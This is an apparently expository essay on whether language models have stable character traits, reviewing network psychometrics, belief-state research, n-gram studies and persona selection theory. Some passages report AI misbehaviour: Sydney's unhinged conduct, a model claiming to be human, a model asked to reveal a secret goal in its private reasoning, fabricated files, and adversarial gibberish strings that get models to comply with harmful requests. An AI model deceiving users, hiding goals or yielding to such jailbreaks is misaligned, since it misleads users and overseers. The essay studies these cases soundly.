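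(0.8 × 4ᵏ + 0.2) / (4ᵏ + 1).

A program could keep a running tally of *k* and look up each prediction in a table. It might count a sentence as friendly if it contains "thank you" or an exclamation mark. As long as these cues reliably identify friendly sentences, the program's predictions will exactly match the ideal predictor's, so no one could tell the two apart by their tone. One could say that the tally represents the author's temperament, but it is computed entirely from surface wording.

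A cruder program can be just as steady without any information about the two authors. It starts with a list of one friendly and one unfriendly sentence. It picks a sentence from the list at random, writes a new one in the same tone, adds it to the list and repeats. The tones of any two sentences it writes have a correlation of 1/3, however far apart the sentences are, which is close to the corpus's 0.36. Each document settles at its own share of friendly sentences, anywhere from almost none to almost all, because the program keeps copying the tones it happened to choose early on.

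The research organisation Rethink Priorities describes a similar process in language models, which it calls self-mimicry. A model predicts what comes next from its own earlier output, just as it does from any other text. This is why early models tended to fall into loops. Once a sentence had appeared several times, the most likely continuation was another repetition. Commercial chatbots are also usually set up so that different machines may handle successive replies, and each machine recalculates the conversation from its text. A mood that lasts from one reply to the next then has to come from the transcript or the model's fixed weights.

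Rethink Priorities suggests that this may explain Sydney's long conversation with Kevin Roose. Sydney's replies became longer and more repetitive and used more emojis over the conversation. A slight initial leaning towards such replies could have grown as the model copied its earlier replies, until an unhinged declaration of love was a likely continuation. This is a conjecture, like the other explanations of Sydney, but it weakens the evidence from conversations in which a model's temperament stays the same, because copying can also keep a tone steady.

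A harder test is whether the trait transfers to behaviour with different wording. Suppose a document has been full of thanks, and a neighbour now asks to borrow the author's car. A predictor that has inferred a warm author will predict that the author agrees. The program that counts exclamation marks has no basis for predicting the answer unless its training text paired thanks with lending. If it did, one more learned link would let the program predict the right answer from its tally. A convincing test therefore needs behaviour that the training text did not pair with the original cues, and even then a chain of links through other words might connect them.

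Hanson's exam questions suggest another way to make the test harder, which is to use characters whose wording conflicts with their traits. For example, a con artist may thank the victim in every line, and a devoted friend may be blunt. A predictor that relies on polite phrases will wrongly predict that the con artist returns the money.

Rethink Priorities describes an experiment that comes close to testing transfer. Researchers added text to a model's training data stating that Pangolin, an imaginary language model, answers in German even when the question is in English. When they later asked the model to continue a script in which Pangolin spoke next, it wrote in German. A statement that someone speaks German looks nothing like a reply in German, so a link between similar wordings cannot explain the result. Still, answering in German is a single habit, much narrower than a temperament. Rethink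 Priorities also sees no sign that the model took itself to be Pangolin, since it only had to predict what Pangolin would write.

Using a made-up name let the researchers control what the model had read about Pangolin. Outsiders can seldom be sure that a model has never seen warmth or hostility paired with another behaviour. Bender and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3's training data was not openly available, and without the data a skeptic can always suppose that the two behaviours occurred together somewhere in it.

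## Whether many weak associations can add up to a trait

A chain of associations could lead from thanking people to lending them the car even if no training document mentions both. Perhaps a temperament is just many such weak associations between behaviours that happen to be friendly. Psychologists have a similar theory about people, in which the parts of a trait support one another and no hidden variable causes them.

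### Parties and people

Questionnaires on extraversion include statements such as "I like to go to parties" and "I like people". People who agree with one tend to agree with the other, and the usual explanation is that extraversion causes both answers. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, propose instead that liking people and liking parties affect each other directly. As their subtitle puts it, you can't like parties if you don't like people. Someone who goes to parties also meets people and may come to like them. On this network theory of personality, extraversion is a set of feelings, thoughts and habits that sustain one another, rather than a single cause behind them.

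A simple model shows how weak links can have a large joint effect. Suppose that each behaviour is either friendly, coded +1, or unfriendly, coded −1, and let *s* be the sum of the codes. If every pair of behaviours has a link of the same strength σ, the network gives each possible pattern of behaviours a probability proportional to

exp(σs²/2).

Patterns in which most behaviours agree have a large *s*², so they are more likely. Physicists call this the Curie–Weiss model and devised it for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another. With σ = 0.1, the correlation between any two behaviours depends on how many others are in the network:

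| Behaviours in the network | Correlation between any two |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.89 |

In the network of 20 behaviours, at least 18 agree 96% of the time, even though each link has little effect by itself. Without a bias, the network settles on friendly and unfriendly equally often, but a slight bias can make one much more likely. If each behaviour on its own would be friendly 52.5% of the time, most of the behaviours in the network are friendly about 87% of the time. A consistent temperament can therefore arise without anyone designing it or any single variable producing it.

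This result requires every link to make behaviours more alike. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, say it is often unrealistic to assume that everything is connected to everything else equally strongly. If each behaviour had links to only two or three others, or if some links made behaviours less alike, the correlations could stay small however many behaviours there were.

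In a comment on the network theory, Wilt and colleagues (2012) agree that psychologists shouldn't treat a dimension as real merely because a statistical analysis of questionnaires produced it. But they object that many people who argue that traits are causes don't make this mistake. Some have proposed specific brain systems that connect a person's genes with a whole range of behaviour, and Wilt and colleagues think the network theory overlooks this work. Liking parties and liking people might influence each other and also have a common biological cause.

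A language model's behaviours have fewer chances to influence one another than a person's do. Within a conversation, one friendly reply can make the next more likely through the self-mimicry that Rethink Priorities describes. But the weights stay fixed between conversations, so one conversation can't affect another unless the system saves something from it. If a chatbot is warm to two users in separate conversations, any mutual reinforcement must have happened during training, when an adjustment to the weights that made one friendly response more likely also made others more likely.

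### The same correlations from a hidden cause

It would be convenient if correlations between behaviours could show whether a network or a hidden variable produced them. Kruis and Maris show that they can't, using a piece of mathematics that the mathematician Mark Kac had applied to magnets. For any sum *s*,

exp(σs²/2) = the average of exp(√σ · s · θ),

where θ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

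The left side is the network formula, in which the behaviours affect one another through the square of their sum. On the right the square is gone. Since *s* is a sum, exp(√σ · s · θ) is a product with one factor for each behaviour, and so the behaviours are independent of one another once θ is fixed. Each is friendly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2√σ · θ)),

which rises with θ. In other words, θ does everything that psychologists expect of a temperament. The right side turns out to be a version of the Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring tests, in which a person's hidden ability is the only reason why their answers correlate.

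Three behaviours with σ = 0.5 make a small enough example to work through. There are eight possible patterns. In two of them all three behaviours agree, so *s* is 3 or −3 and the weight is exp(2.25) ≈ 9.49. In the other six, *s* is 1 or −1 and the weight is exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28. The probability that all three agree is therefore

(2 × 9.49) / (2 × 9.49 + 6 × 1.28) ≈ 71%,

compared with 25% if the behaviours were independent. The hidden-variable model gives the same 71%, and the same probability for every one of the eight patterns. (The bell curve is only a step in the derivation. In the finished model, temperaments cluster around two values, at which people act in a friendly way about 93% and 7% of the time.) No quantity of observations could favour one model over the other.

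When links differ in strength, one hidden variable may not be enough. The Ising model, also from the physics of magnets, gives each pair of behaviours its own link strength. Kruis and Maris rewrite it with several hidden variables, at most one for each behaviour. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, examine how such networks relate to item response theory, the family of hidden-variable models that includes the Rasch model. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) also presents the two kinds of model as equivalent. Data can therefore count against one common cause that affects all behaviours equally, but they can't rule out hidden causes altogether. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) warns that using a network model's statistics does not commit a researcher to one mechanism, even though network theory does make claims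 about what traits are.

Kruis and Maris add a third mechanism, selection, which matters for systems that learn from published text. Suppose the three behaviours are independent in everything people write, but an editor accepts every story in which a character's behaviours agree and only 13.5% of the rest. In the accepted stories, all three behaviours again agree 71% of the time. Editors and readers probably prefer consistent characters, so a model could learn stronger correlations from fiction than exist in life.

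### Forcing one behaviour

The two accounts predict different results if an experimenter makes the first behaviour friendly, whatever it would otherwise have been. In the network, its links then make the other two more likely to be friendly. The pattern in which both are friendly has a weight of exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, and the other three patterns have a weight of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 each, so the second behaviour is friendly with probability (4.48 + 0.61) / (4.48 + 3 × 0.61) ≈ 81%. Under a common cause, changing one symptom of the temperament doesn't change the temperament, so the other two behaviours are no more likely to be friendly than before.

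| | Network | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three behaviours agree | 71% | 71% |
| The second is friendly when an observer sees that the first is | 81% | 81% |
| The second is friendly when an experimenter forces the first to be | 81% | 50% |

Selection and a common cause give the same result if the experimenter alters stories that the editor has already accepted. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to change the supposed cause itself.

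Forcing a behaviour on a language model by writing a friendly reply into its context doesn't work as a test, because the model can take the reply as evidence of who is writing. For the corpus with one warm and one curt author, the ideal predictor treats an inserted friendly sentence as evidence of the warm author and raises the chance of another from 50% to 68%. Judged by the table, the predictor would look like a network, although its predictions depend on a hidden variable. A person whose hand someone else guides through a thank-you note knows who wrote it, but the predictor has only the text, which doesn't show that the sentence was forced.

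The drift towards harmful answers that Ward and colleagues saw in their weaker model is ambiguous in the same way. It would occur if harmful replies simply made further harmful replies more likely, or if the model had inferred that the speaker was harmful.

Intervening on the activations avoids the problem because it adds no words to the text. Researchers can change an internal state by steering and then measure each behaviour in a fresh conversation, so that one reply can't influence the next. If the state is a common cause, many kinds of behaviour should change together, whereas altering one of many separate links should mainly affect the behaviour that depends on it. The results may still be hard to interpret, since a large enough change could disturb many separate links at once.

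### Words that never meet

The argument against character assumed that shallow association links only things that occur together or look alike. But words that never occur together can become linked because they keep similar company, which is called second-order association. Suppose that a program counts how often three adjectives appear near three verbs:

| | smiled | helped | sneered |
|---|---|---|---|
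| gentle | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| generous | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| spiteful | 0 | 3 | 4 |

"Gentle" and "generous" may never appear in the same sentence in this corpus. To compare them, the program multiplies their counts column by column, adds the results and divides by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Each row here has a length of 5, so the similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96. For "gentle" and "spiteful", the similarity is only 9/25 = 0.36.

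The link is shallow because every number in this calculation comes from nearby text, yet it connects words that never appear together in that text. If the corpus also contains descriptions of generous people lending money, the program can predict that a gentle character will lend some too. This weakens the argument that shallow association can't produce a trait, but it also weakens the transfer test for an inferred character, since links of this kind could pass it.

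The words that large models associate with each other carry information about how the models' activations are organised. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, collected over 17.5 million responses from eight models to 5,000 nouns. In one task a model gave five associates for a word, and in the other it chose the two most closely related words from a list of 16. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses, even if neither was ever a response to the other. These similarities helped to predict how alike the nouns' activations were, even for held-out nouns, and added information beyond standard word vectors. The forced choices matched the activations considerably better than free association did. However, common nouns are very different from temperaments, and the match doesn't show what the models do with this organisation.

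A trained network is also unlikely to store anything like a full table of how often words appear near each other. It can save space by giving each word a few numbers, one of which might place the word on a scale from spiteful to gentle. If the network uses that number whenever it predicts how a character will behave, the number is a common cause of those predictions, even though it began as a summary of word counts. The theory of many weak links and the theory of a hidden variable could then both be right, because the network would have learned a hidden variable from many weak links.

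### Traits already in the language

Psychologists derived their best-known list of traits from vocabulary. The lexical hypothesis holds that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most in daily life, and a 1936 inventory listed about 18,000 such words. Decades of statistical work on how people rate one another reduced these to the "Big Five" dimensions, which include extraversion and agreeableness.

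Language models can recover much of this structure without rating anyone. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Cutler and Condon (2023) found that the similarities between trait words in language models line up with those in human judgements. Suh and colleagues (2024) took a model's next-token probabilities for trait adjectives, reduced them to a few dimensions and obtained factors corresponding to the Big Five. Both results concern single adjectives and come from trained models, so they don't show that simple counting would be enough. They do suggest that a system can learn from text alone which traits go together.

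Geng and colleagues looked for the same structure in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales were closely related if characters who scored high on one also scored high on the other.

To represent the traits in the model, Geng and colleagues had Qwen play characters from opposite ends of each scale in everyday scenarios. One prompt told it that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. A second model filtered out replies that did not clearly express the intended trait. For each trait, they averaged Qwen's activations at each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction of 3,584 numbers. They could then check whether traits that go together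 in human ratings also have similar directions in the model.

The human and model relations largely agree, with a correlation of 0.765 over the 385 scales that passed all the filters. Some of this agreement comes from near-synonyms, but the correlation was still 0.708 without them. On a subset of 220 scales, the correlation was 0.775 when the prompts named a character and a trait, and 0.635 when they named only the trait. Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation among the directions. One ran roughly from ignorant to knowledgeable and the other from cold to warm, much like the two dimensions psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgements of trait words.

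Geng and colleagues also tested the trait directions on new text. They fed Qwen the quoted lines of 256 characters it had not played, and compared its activations with each direction. The resulting profiles correlated with the human ratings at a median of 0.33 across all the scales, and 0.40 across the 195 scales on which the model and the raters had agreed most. The lines contained almost no trait words, so the method can't have worked by spotting words like "brave". It could still have worked by second-order association, since brave characters may favour certain other words. Qwen may also have learned from its training text who spoke some of the famous lines.

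On the better-matched scales, 7% of the characters had profiles that correlated negatively with the human ratings. Geng and colleagues attribute these cases to characters whose way of speaking doesn't match their personality. Little John, for example, is a blunt but devoted friend to Robin Hood, and the method scored his lines as cold and self-interested. But the human raters knew the whole story, and a person who had read only Little John's lines might have made the same mistake.

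Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure of personality impressions is latent in language, and that any capable learner would probably pick it up. They tested one model, and they note that finding a matching structure in it doesn't show that the model uses that structure. Their human data are ratings of invented people, so they show which traits the raters thought went together, and real people's conduct might not fit those groupings as neatly.

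These findings undercut any test that infers a chatbot's character from correlations between its traits. Suppose a researcher gives a personality questionnaire to a hundred chatbots and finds that the ones that claim to like parties also claim to like people. They might have a trait of extraversion, or they might only have learned which statements fit together in English. Giving the questionnaire to one chatbot with a hundred different personas is no better, because the researcher has then supplied the common cause of the answers in the prompt.

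A fairer test would first estimate from word statistics how strongly each pair of answers should correlate, and then count only the correlation beyond that estimate. Geng and colleagues did a mild version of this by removing near-synonyms, but that keeps the many pairs of traits that are related without meaning the same thing. A network of associations could still explain the remaining correlation as well as a hidden cause could, so researchers would need steering to choose between them. They would also need to observe the chatbots' behavior to find out whether it matches their answers.

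## The argument that larger models form deeper representations of character

The case for the other side begins with the people who wrote the training text:

1. What people write depends on their aims, beliefs and temperament.
2. The best possible prediction of a text therefore requires inferring these things about its author.
3. Larger models that train for longer come closer to the best possible prediction, so they infer more about authors.
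4. What a model infers about people also shapes what it writes when it answers as itself.

If this argument is right, a chatbot can have a trait without anyone writing it in. A model that learned to represent warm people, because this helps it predict what they write, could thank users, forgive their mistakes and agree to tedious favours, even though these replies share no wording. Step 1 is hard to dispute, but each of the other steps could be wrong. A model might predict text well without inferring anything about who wrote it, a larger model might improve in other ways, and a model might represent many kinds of people without behaving like any of them.

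### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, supports the first two steps with a picture of human action from philosophy. A person has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D* about how it should be. These lead to an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance *U*. With "~" meaning "is a random draw from", the process is:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D)
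I ~ p(I | B, D)
U ~ p(U | I)

A training corpus contains only utterances, but a predictor can infer things about the speakers from them. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so the predictor can't rely on having seen the sentence before. To continue it plausibly, the predictor needs some representation of what else someone who believes this would believe.

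Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believes a set of statements A, the second believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, none of which named its author. A probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

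That may be as good as any reader could do. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author of the third kind has a 1 in 16 chance of writing five statements that all come from one set. Even a perfect reader would then misjudge about 2% of the articles.

Andreas also set the network's starting activations to their average over articles by A authors. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and text typical of the third kind the rest of the time. Without this change, its articles divided almost evenly among the three kinds of author. Like the ideal predictor of the warm and the curt author, it could keep to one author within a document but had no settled view of its own.

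For real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. This unit alone classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

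The same network still made serious grammatical errors, so a model can represent something about authors well before it is large or fluent. But a reviewer's opinion of a pair of trousers is much narrower than a temperament, and the reviewer may not hold it beyond the review. Andreas's three variables don't include temperament, although he acknowledges in a footnote that real text also depends on states such as emotion.

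Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then influence what the model writes. In the paper's opening example, a version of GPT-3 follows the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by adding that grilled cheese was the mother's favourite food and that she always made it when the narrator was a child. Either sentence would be fine alone, but no author with a coherent memory would write both. Andreas suggests that such a model has failed to infer the author's state or failed to use it, and notes that learning hidden variables from unlabelled data often recovers the wrong ones.

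### Beliefs about hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offer a more general reason to expect such inferences. They study text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of their examples repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, with one hidden state for each of the three positions in the cycle. A reader who joins partway through has to work out the position from the digits alone.

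The reader's belief state is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. After each new token *x*, the rules of probability turn it into

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position and sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces this digit and the random position produces it half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 that it was the fixed 1. If another 1 follows, the reader can be certain of the position, because two 1s in a row only occur when the random digit after the fixed 1 is also a 1, and so the next digit must be 0.

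Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is 0 half the time. But the digit after that is always 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A predictor that kept only what it needed for the next digit would lose information it needs one step later. Similarly, a warm author and a curt one may both be about to write "Dear", but a reader who can tell them apart will predict the rest of the letter better.

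A transformer can look back at earlier text, so it may not need to represent the whole belief state as it goes along. To test whether it does, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal belief states for this process form an intricate fractal when drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. They recorded the network's 64 final-layer activations for every possible input and looked for the two-dimensional projection that best matched the ideal beliefs, which showed the same fractal.

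They also checked that the method wasn't producing the pattern by itself. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the projection on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

A second process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They followed the distances between next-token predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore represented more than predicting the next token requires. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

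In both processes, the next token can depend on tokens any distance back, so these networks had learned something that an n-gram model cannot represent exactly. Shai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the people represented in real training data are like separate processes. A model reading a new text would have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in, a distinction close to the one between temperament and mood.

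Shai and colleagues studied processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The full belief state for real language would be too large for the network, so the network would have to compress it and might lose information about temperament. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without this simple geometric layout. So ideal prediction may require a network to distinguish the hidden states, but it doesn't require the form of representation that researchers usually know how to find.

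### Beyond word counts

Step 3 concerns real models, which are far from ideal. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tracked what such models learn during training. They used the Pythia models, a family with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, because the developers had published copies saved at many stages of training. They generated text that matched the training corpus's frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens but was otherwise random, then measured how well each saved copy predicted it.

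The models first became good at predicting artificial text based on single-token frequencies, and slightly later at predicting text based on token pairs. Both abilities peaked between about 64 and 256 training steps, then declined until about step 1,000. This decline would be expected if the models' predictions had come to depend on patterns in real writing that the artificial text lacks.

After that, the models improved on the artificial text again. Belrose and colleagues think this is because the models had learned to pick up patterns from the text they are given. Their evidence is that copies of the largest model saved late in training predicted better the further they got into an artificial text, while early copies did about equally well throughout. The smallest models eventually got worse again, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to keep both the simple statistics and the complex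 ones. Longer training therefore takes models beyond the simplest word counts, but the experiment doesn't show what they learn instead.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests how much of a trained transformer's output simple counts can match. Each of Nguyen's rules for counting uses at most the last seven tokens, and keeps each one, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard. For example, when a sentence begins "Roxy loved to", the best rule replaces "Roxy" with a wildcard and counts what follows a full stop, any token and "loved to", in that order, in the training stories. The most common continuation is "play", which the transformer also predicted, although this story continued with "climb".

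| Share of tokens on which the top predictions agree | Children's stories (160 million weights) | Wikipedia (1.4 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer and the best of 378 rules | 79% | 68% |
| Transformer and one rule that uses the longest match | 57% | 44% |
| Transformer and the actual text | 70% | 55% |

The figures in the first row make the transformer look more like an n-gram model than it is. Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after seeing the transformer's prediction, so the rules can't predict text on their own without a way to choose among them. For this reason, Nguyen calls the result a description and not an explanation.

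A model might even use a representation of character to choose among rules. Suppose that one rule would continue a letter with "sorry" and another with "nonsense". If a model follows the first in letters by gentle people and the second in letters by rude ones, the rules will match every word it writes, but the model could still be choosing between them based on an inference about the author.

Model size made little difference to how closely the predictions matched n-gram rules. On Wikipedia, the agreement with the best rule was 63.8% for a model with 160 million weights and 65.0% for one with 1.4 billion (using a slightly different way of choosing the rule than in the table). Over the same range, the models' accuracy on the actual text rose from 50.0% to 54.9%. They got better at prediction without getting less like n-gram rules, which counts somewhat against step 3. However, even the largest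 is tiny compared with the models behind commercial chatbots. Nguyen thinks the best language models clearly go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request, but suggests that they might apply similar rules to categories of words.

Better prediction is also weak evidence that a model understands people better, because temperament accounts for so little of the difficulty of predicting text. In the corpus with one warm and one curt author, knowing who is writing reduces the loss from predicting tone by about 0.28 bits per sentence. Nguyen's largest Wikipedia model has a loss of about 3.3 bits per token, or 65 bits for a 20-token sentence, and improves on the next smaller model by about 5 bits per sentence. Better grammar and more facts could account for that whole improvement. Real temperaments affect more than tone, and training rewards small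 gains too, but a large model could come much closer to ideal prediction while learning almost nothing new about authors.

There is more direct evidence that networks trained only to predict can represent the situation behind a sequence. Shai and colleagues cite work in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a transformer trained on the game Othello. Andreas describes an experiment with laboratory instructions in which researchers changed a model's representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one. The model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. In other experiments from the same period, models had particular trouble with negation, so a representation that works in laboratory instructions may fail on slightly harder sentences.

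A model can also become good at a task without learning a single general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover some of the cases. One neuron it classifies follows a rule for results between 4 and 6, and favours "5", "05" and "005" but also, oddly, "948" and "891". Character could have the same structure, with one rule for insults, another for requests and another for apologies. Such a model would seem to have a steady temperament in familiar situations but might behave strangely in unfamiliar ones. Its apparent trait would be made up of many weak associations, even if the model were very large.

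Size can make some behaviour worse, which partly supports step 3. Andreas describes a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, as expected if they better predict what people write. A prompt that presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained the answers to the test questions. The models may have inferred what sort of person was answering, or simply continued in the style of a textbook or a conspiracy website.

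### From many characters to one

A model can represent many people without having a character of its own. An influential view called simulator theory compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern kind and cruel people alike but are neither kind nor cruel. Likewise, a single model can produce a hero and a villain in the same story, give them opposite aims and drop both when the scene changes. Prediction alone doesn't favour competent or good characters, because real and fictional people are often neither. On this view, Sydney was one of many characters its model could produce, and a different prompt could have produced another.

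In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this idea to explain how a chatbot gets a lasting character. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and they say the idea is not original to them. According to their theory, a model learns to simulate many different personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

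Under this theory, each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant. If an example shows a patient reply to a rude question, training favours the sorts of characters who would reply that way, along with their other traits. The Assistant might therefore become more forgiving in situations the examples never covered.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The first is that post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new. The second is that adapting an existing ability to simulate people is probably easier than learning to behave like an assistant from scratch. They compare this adaptation to the way evolution modified the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. They expect the first reason to weaken if developers greatly extend post-training.

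Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from chatbots that write as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. In a separate test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, in which it warned itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by giving its goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal.

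These cases are good evidence that pretraining text shapes the Assistant, but shallow associations would produce them too. "Our ancestors" is a common phrase in human writing about diet, and "paperclips" often appears near discussions of an AI's secret goals. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations, for instance with persona vectors, which are activation patterns that correspond to traits.

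Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with coin flips. They wrote a message in which a user says they will give the model a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for help with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

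The missing word was in the user's message, so a pure simulation of the user should have treated the coin as fair. Something the model had learned about the Assistant affected text the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired preferences, that it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes.

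### Characters that run together

Leaks of this kind might be a natural result of learning from written text. Writers leave out most of what doesn't matter, so anything they do mention is likely to matter later. Suppose a story mentions that a man has secretly read his sister's diary. The next time the sister speaks, a good predictor will give a higher probability to a remark about trust, even though she has no idea what he did. Her predicted words then depend on his private knowledge. The predictor can do this without working out what each character knows.

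In a chat, the same shortcut could mix the assistant with the user and with the expected course of the conversation. If training conversations nearly always end in success, the model can predict that everything the task requires will be available, and may invent a missing file. If training penalises "I don't know", the model may learn to answer questions that the character it is simulating could not answer. Developers can correct some of this with further training, and a better predictor might learn to keep characters apart, because real people act on their own knowledge.

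One objection is that the hidden causes models infer may not include the character of a particular person. A model might instead represent how warm the whole conversation is, and use that both to write the assistant's replies and to predict the user's next message. The chatbot would then seem warm with friendly users and cold with rude ones. Steering could help distinguish the two possibilities. If increasing a supposed warmth trait also makes the model predict friendlier messages from the user, the representation probably isn't specific to the assistant.

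### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of behaviour that seem to conflict with their theory. Chatbots make mistakes that a knowledgeable person would not, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They also contradict themselves. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its private reasoning that the sum was right, began its reply by saying that it was wrong, and then apologised and said that it was right. Researchers can also use a search procedure to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to think of a character whom such a string would persuade.

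Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. In the case of the sum, they think the model expects the Assistant to be knowledgeable but also to say no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because these look like trick questions. These expectations conflict, so the simulation is inconsistent. They compare using the gibberish strings to getting a story's author drunk. Such strings often work by making the reply begin with agreement, and a character who has begun to agree will probably continue agreeing.

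This makes the theory harder to refute. Marks and colleagues consider a story in which a character says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, may not have known the correct temperature, or may have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as to send a coded message. They count only the last as evidence against persona selection. But an observer who sees only an odd reply can almost always attribute it to a flawed character or a limited author.

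Testing the explanation requires establishing the model's abilities separately. Ignorance plausibly explains why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" if it gets the count wrong in every setting. It cannot explain the mistake about 3 + 5, because the model's own reasoning contained the right answer. The explanation of that mistake assumes that the question looks like a trick, so one could ask the same yes-or-no question where no one would suspect one, such as when a parent is checking a child's homework. If the wrong "no" disappears, that supports the explanation. If it remains whenever a question has the form "Is *a* + *b* = *c*?", a learned link between that form and the word "no" is the simpler account.

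The coin flips pose a similar problem. Marks and colleagues give the Assistant a different role in each of their explanations, and they say that such observations do little to show which explanation is right. They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their theory covers. The theory's predictions about training are easier to test. If training a model to write insecure code changes its character because only a careless or malicious person would write such code unasked, then training it on the same code should change its character much less when the user has explicitly requested it.

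## Tests of behaviour: whether traits hold across questions, actions and time

Retraining a model changes the thing under study. It is cheaper to leave the model as it is and see whether its apparent traits last. Researchers have asked chatbots to describe themselves, reworded the questions, compared the answers with what the chatbots do, and let them talk at length. The two main views predict roughly the following:

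| Test | If there is only shallow association | If a represented character governs behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description and conduct | They agree only where the training text linked them | They agree, because one cause affects both |
| Rewording a question | The answer changes if the new words have other links | The answer stays much the same |
| A long conversation | The tone follows the text so far | The tone changes slowly, unless the text suggests a different speaker |
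| A larger model | Better imitation, but no closer match between words and conduct | A closer match and more stability |

These predictions are loose. Mischel observed that even in people, questionnaire scores are only weakly related to other measures, so a real trait may produce only weak correlations. A model could also have a character but describe it badly.

### Personality questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models. One has 300 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", and the other has 44. For each statement, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible ratings, such as 1 to 5. Every statement had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

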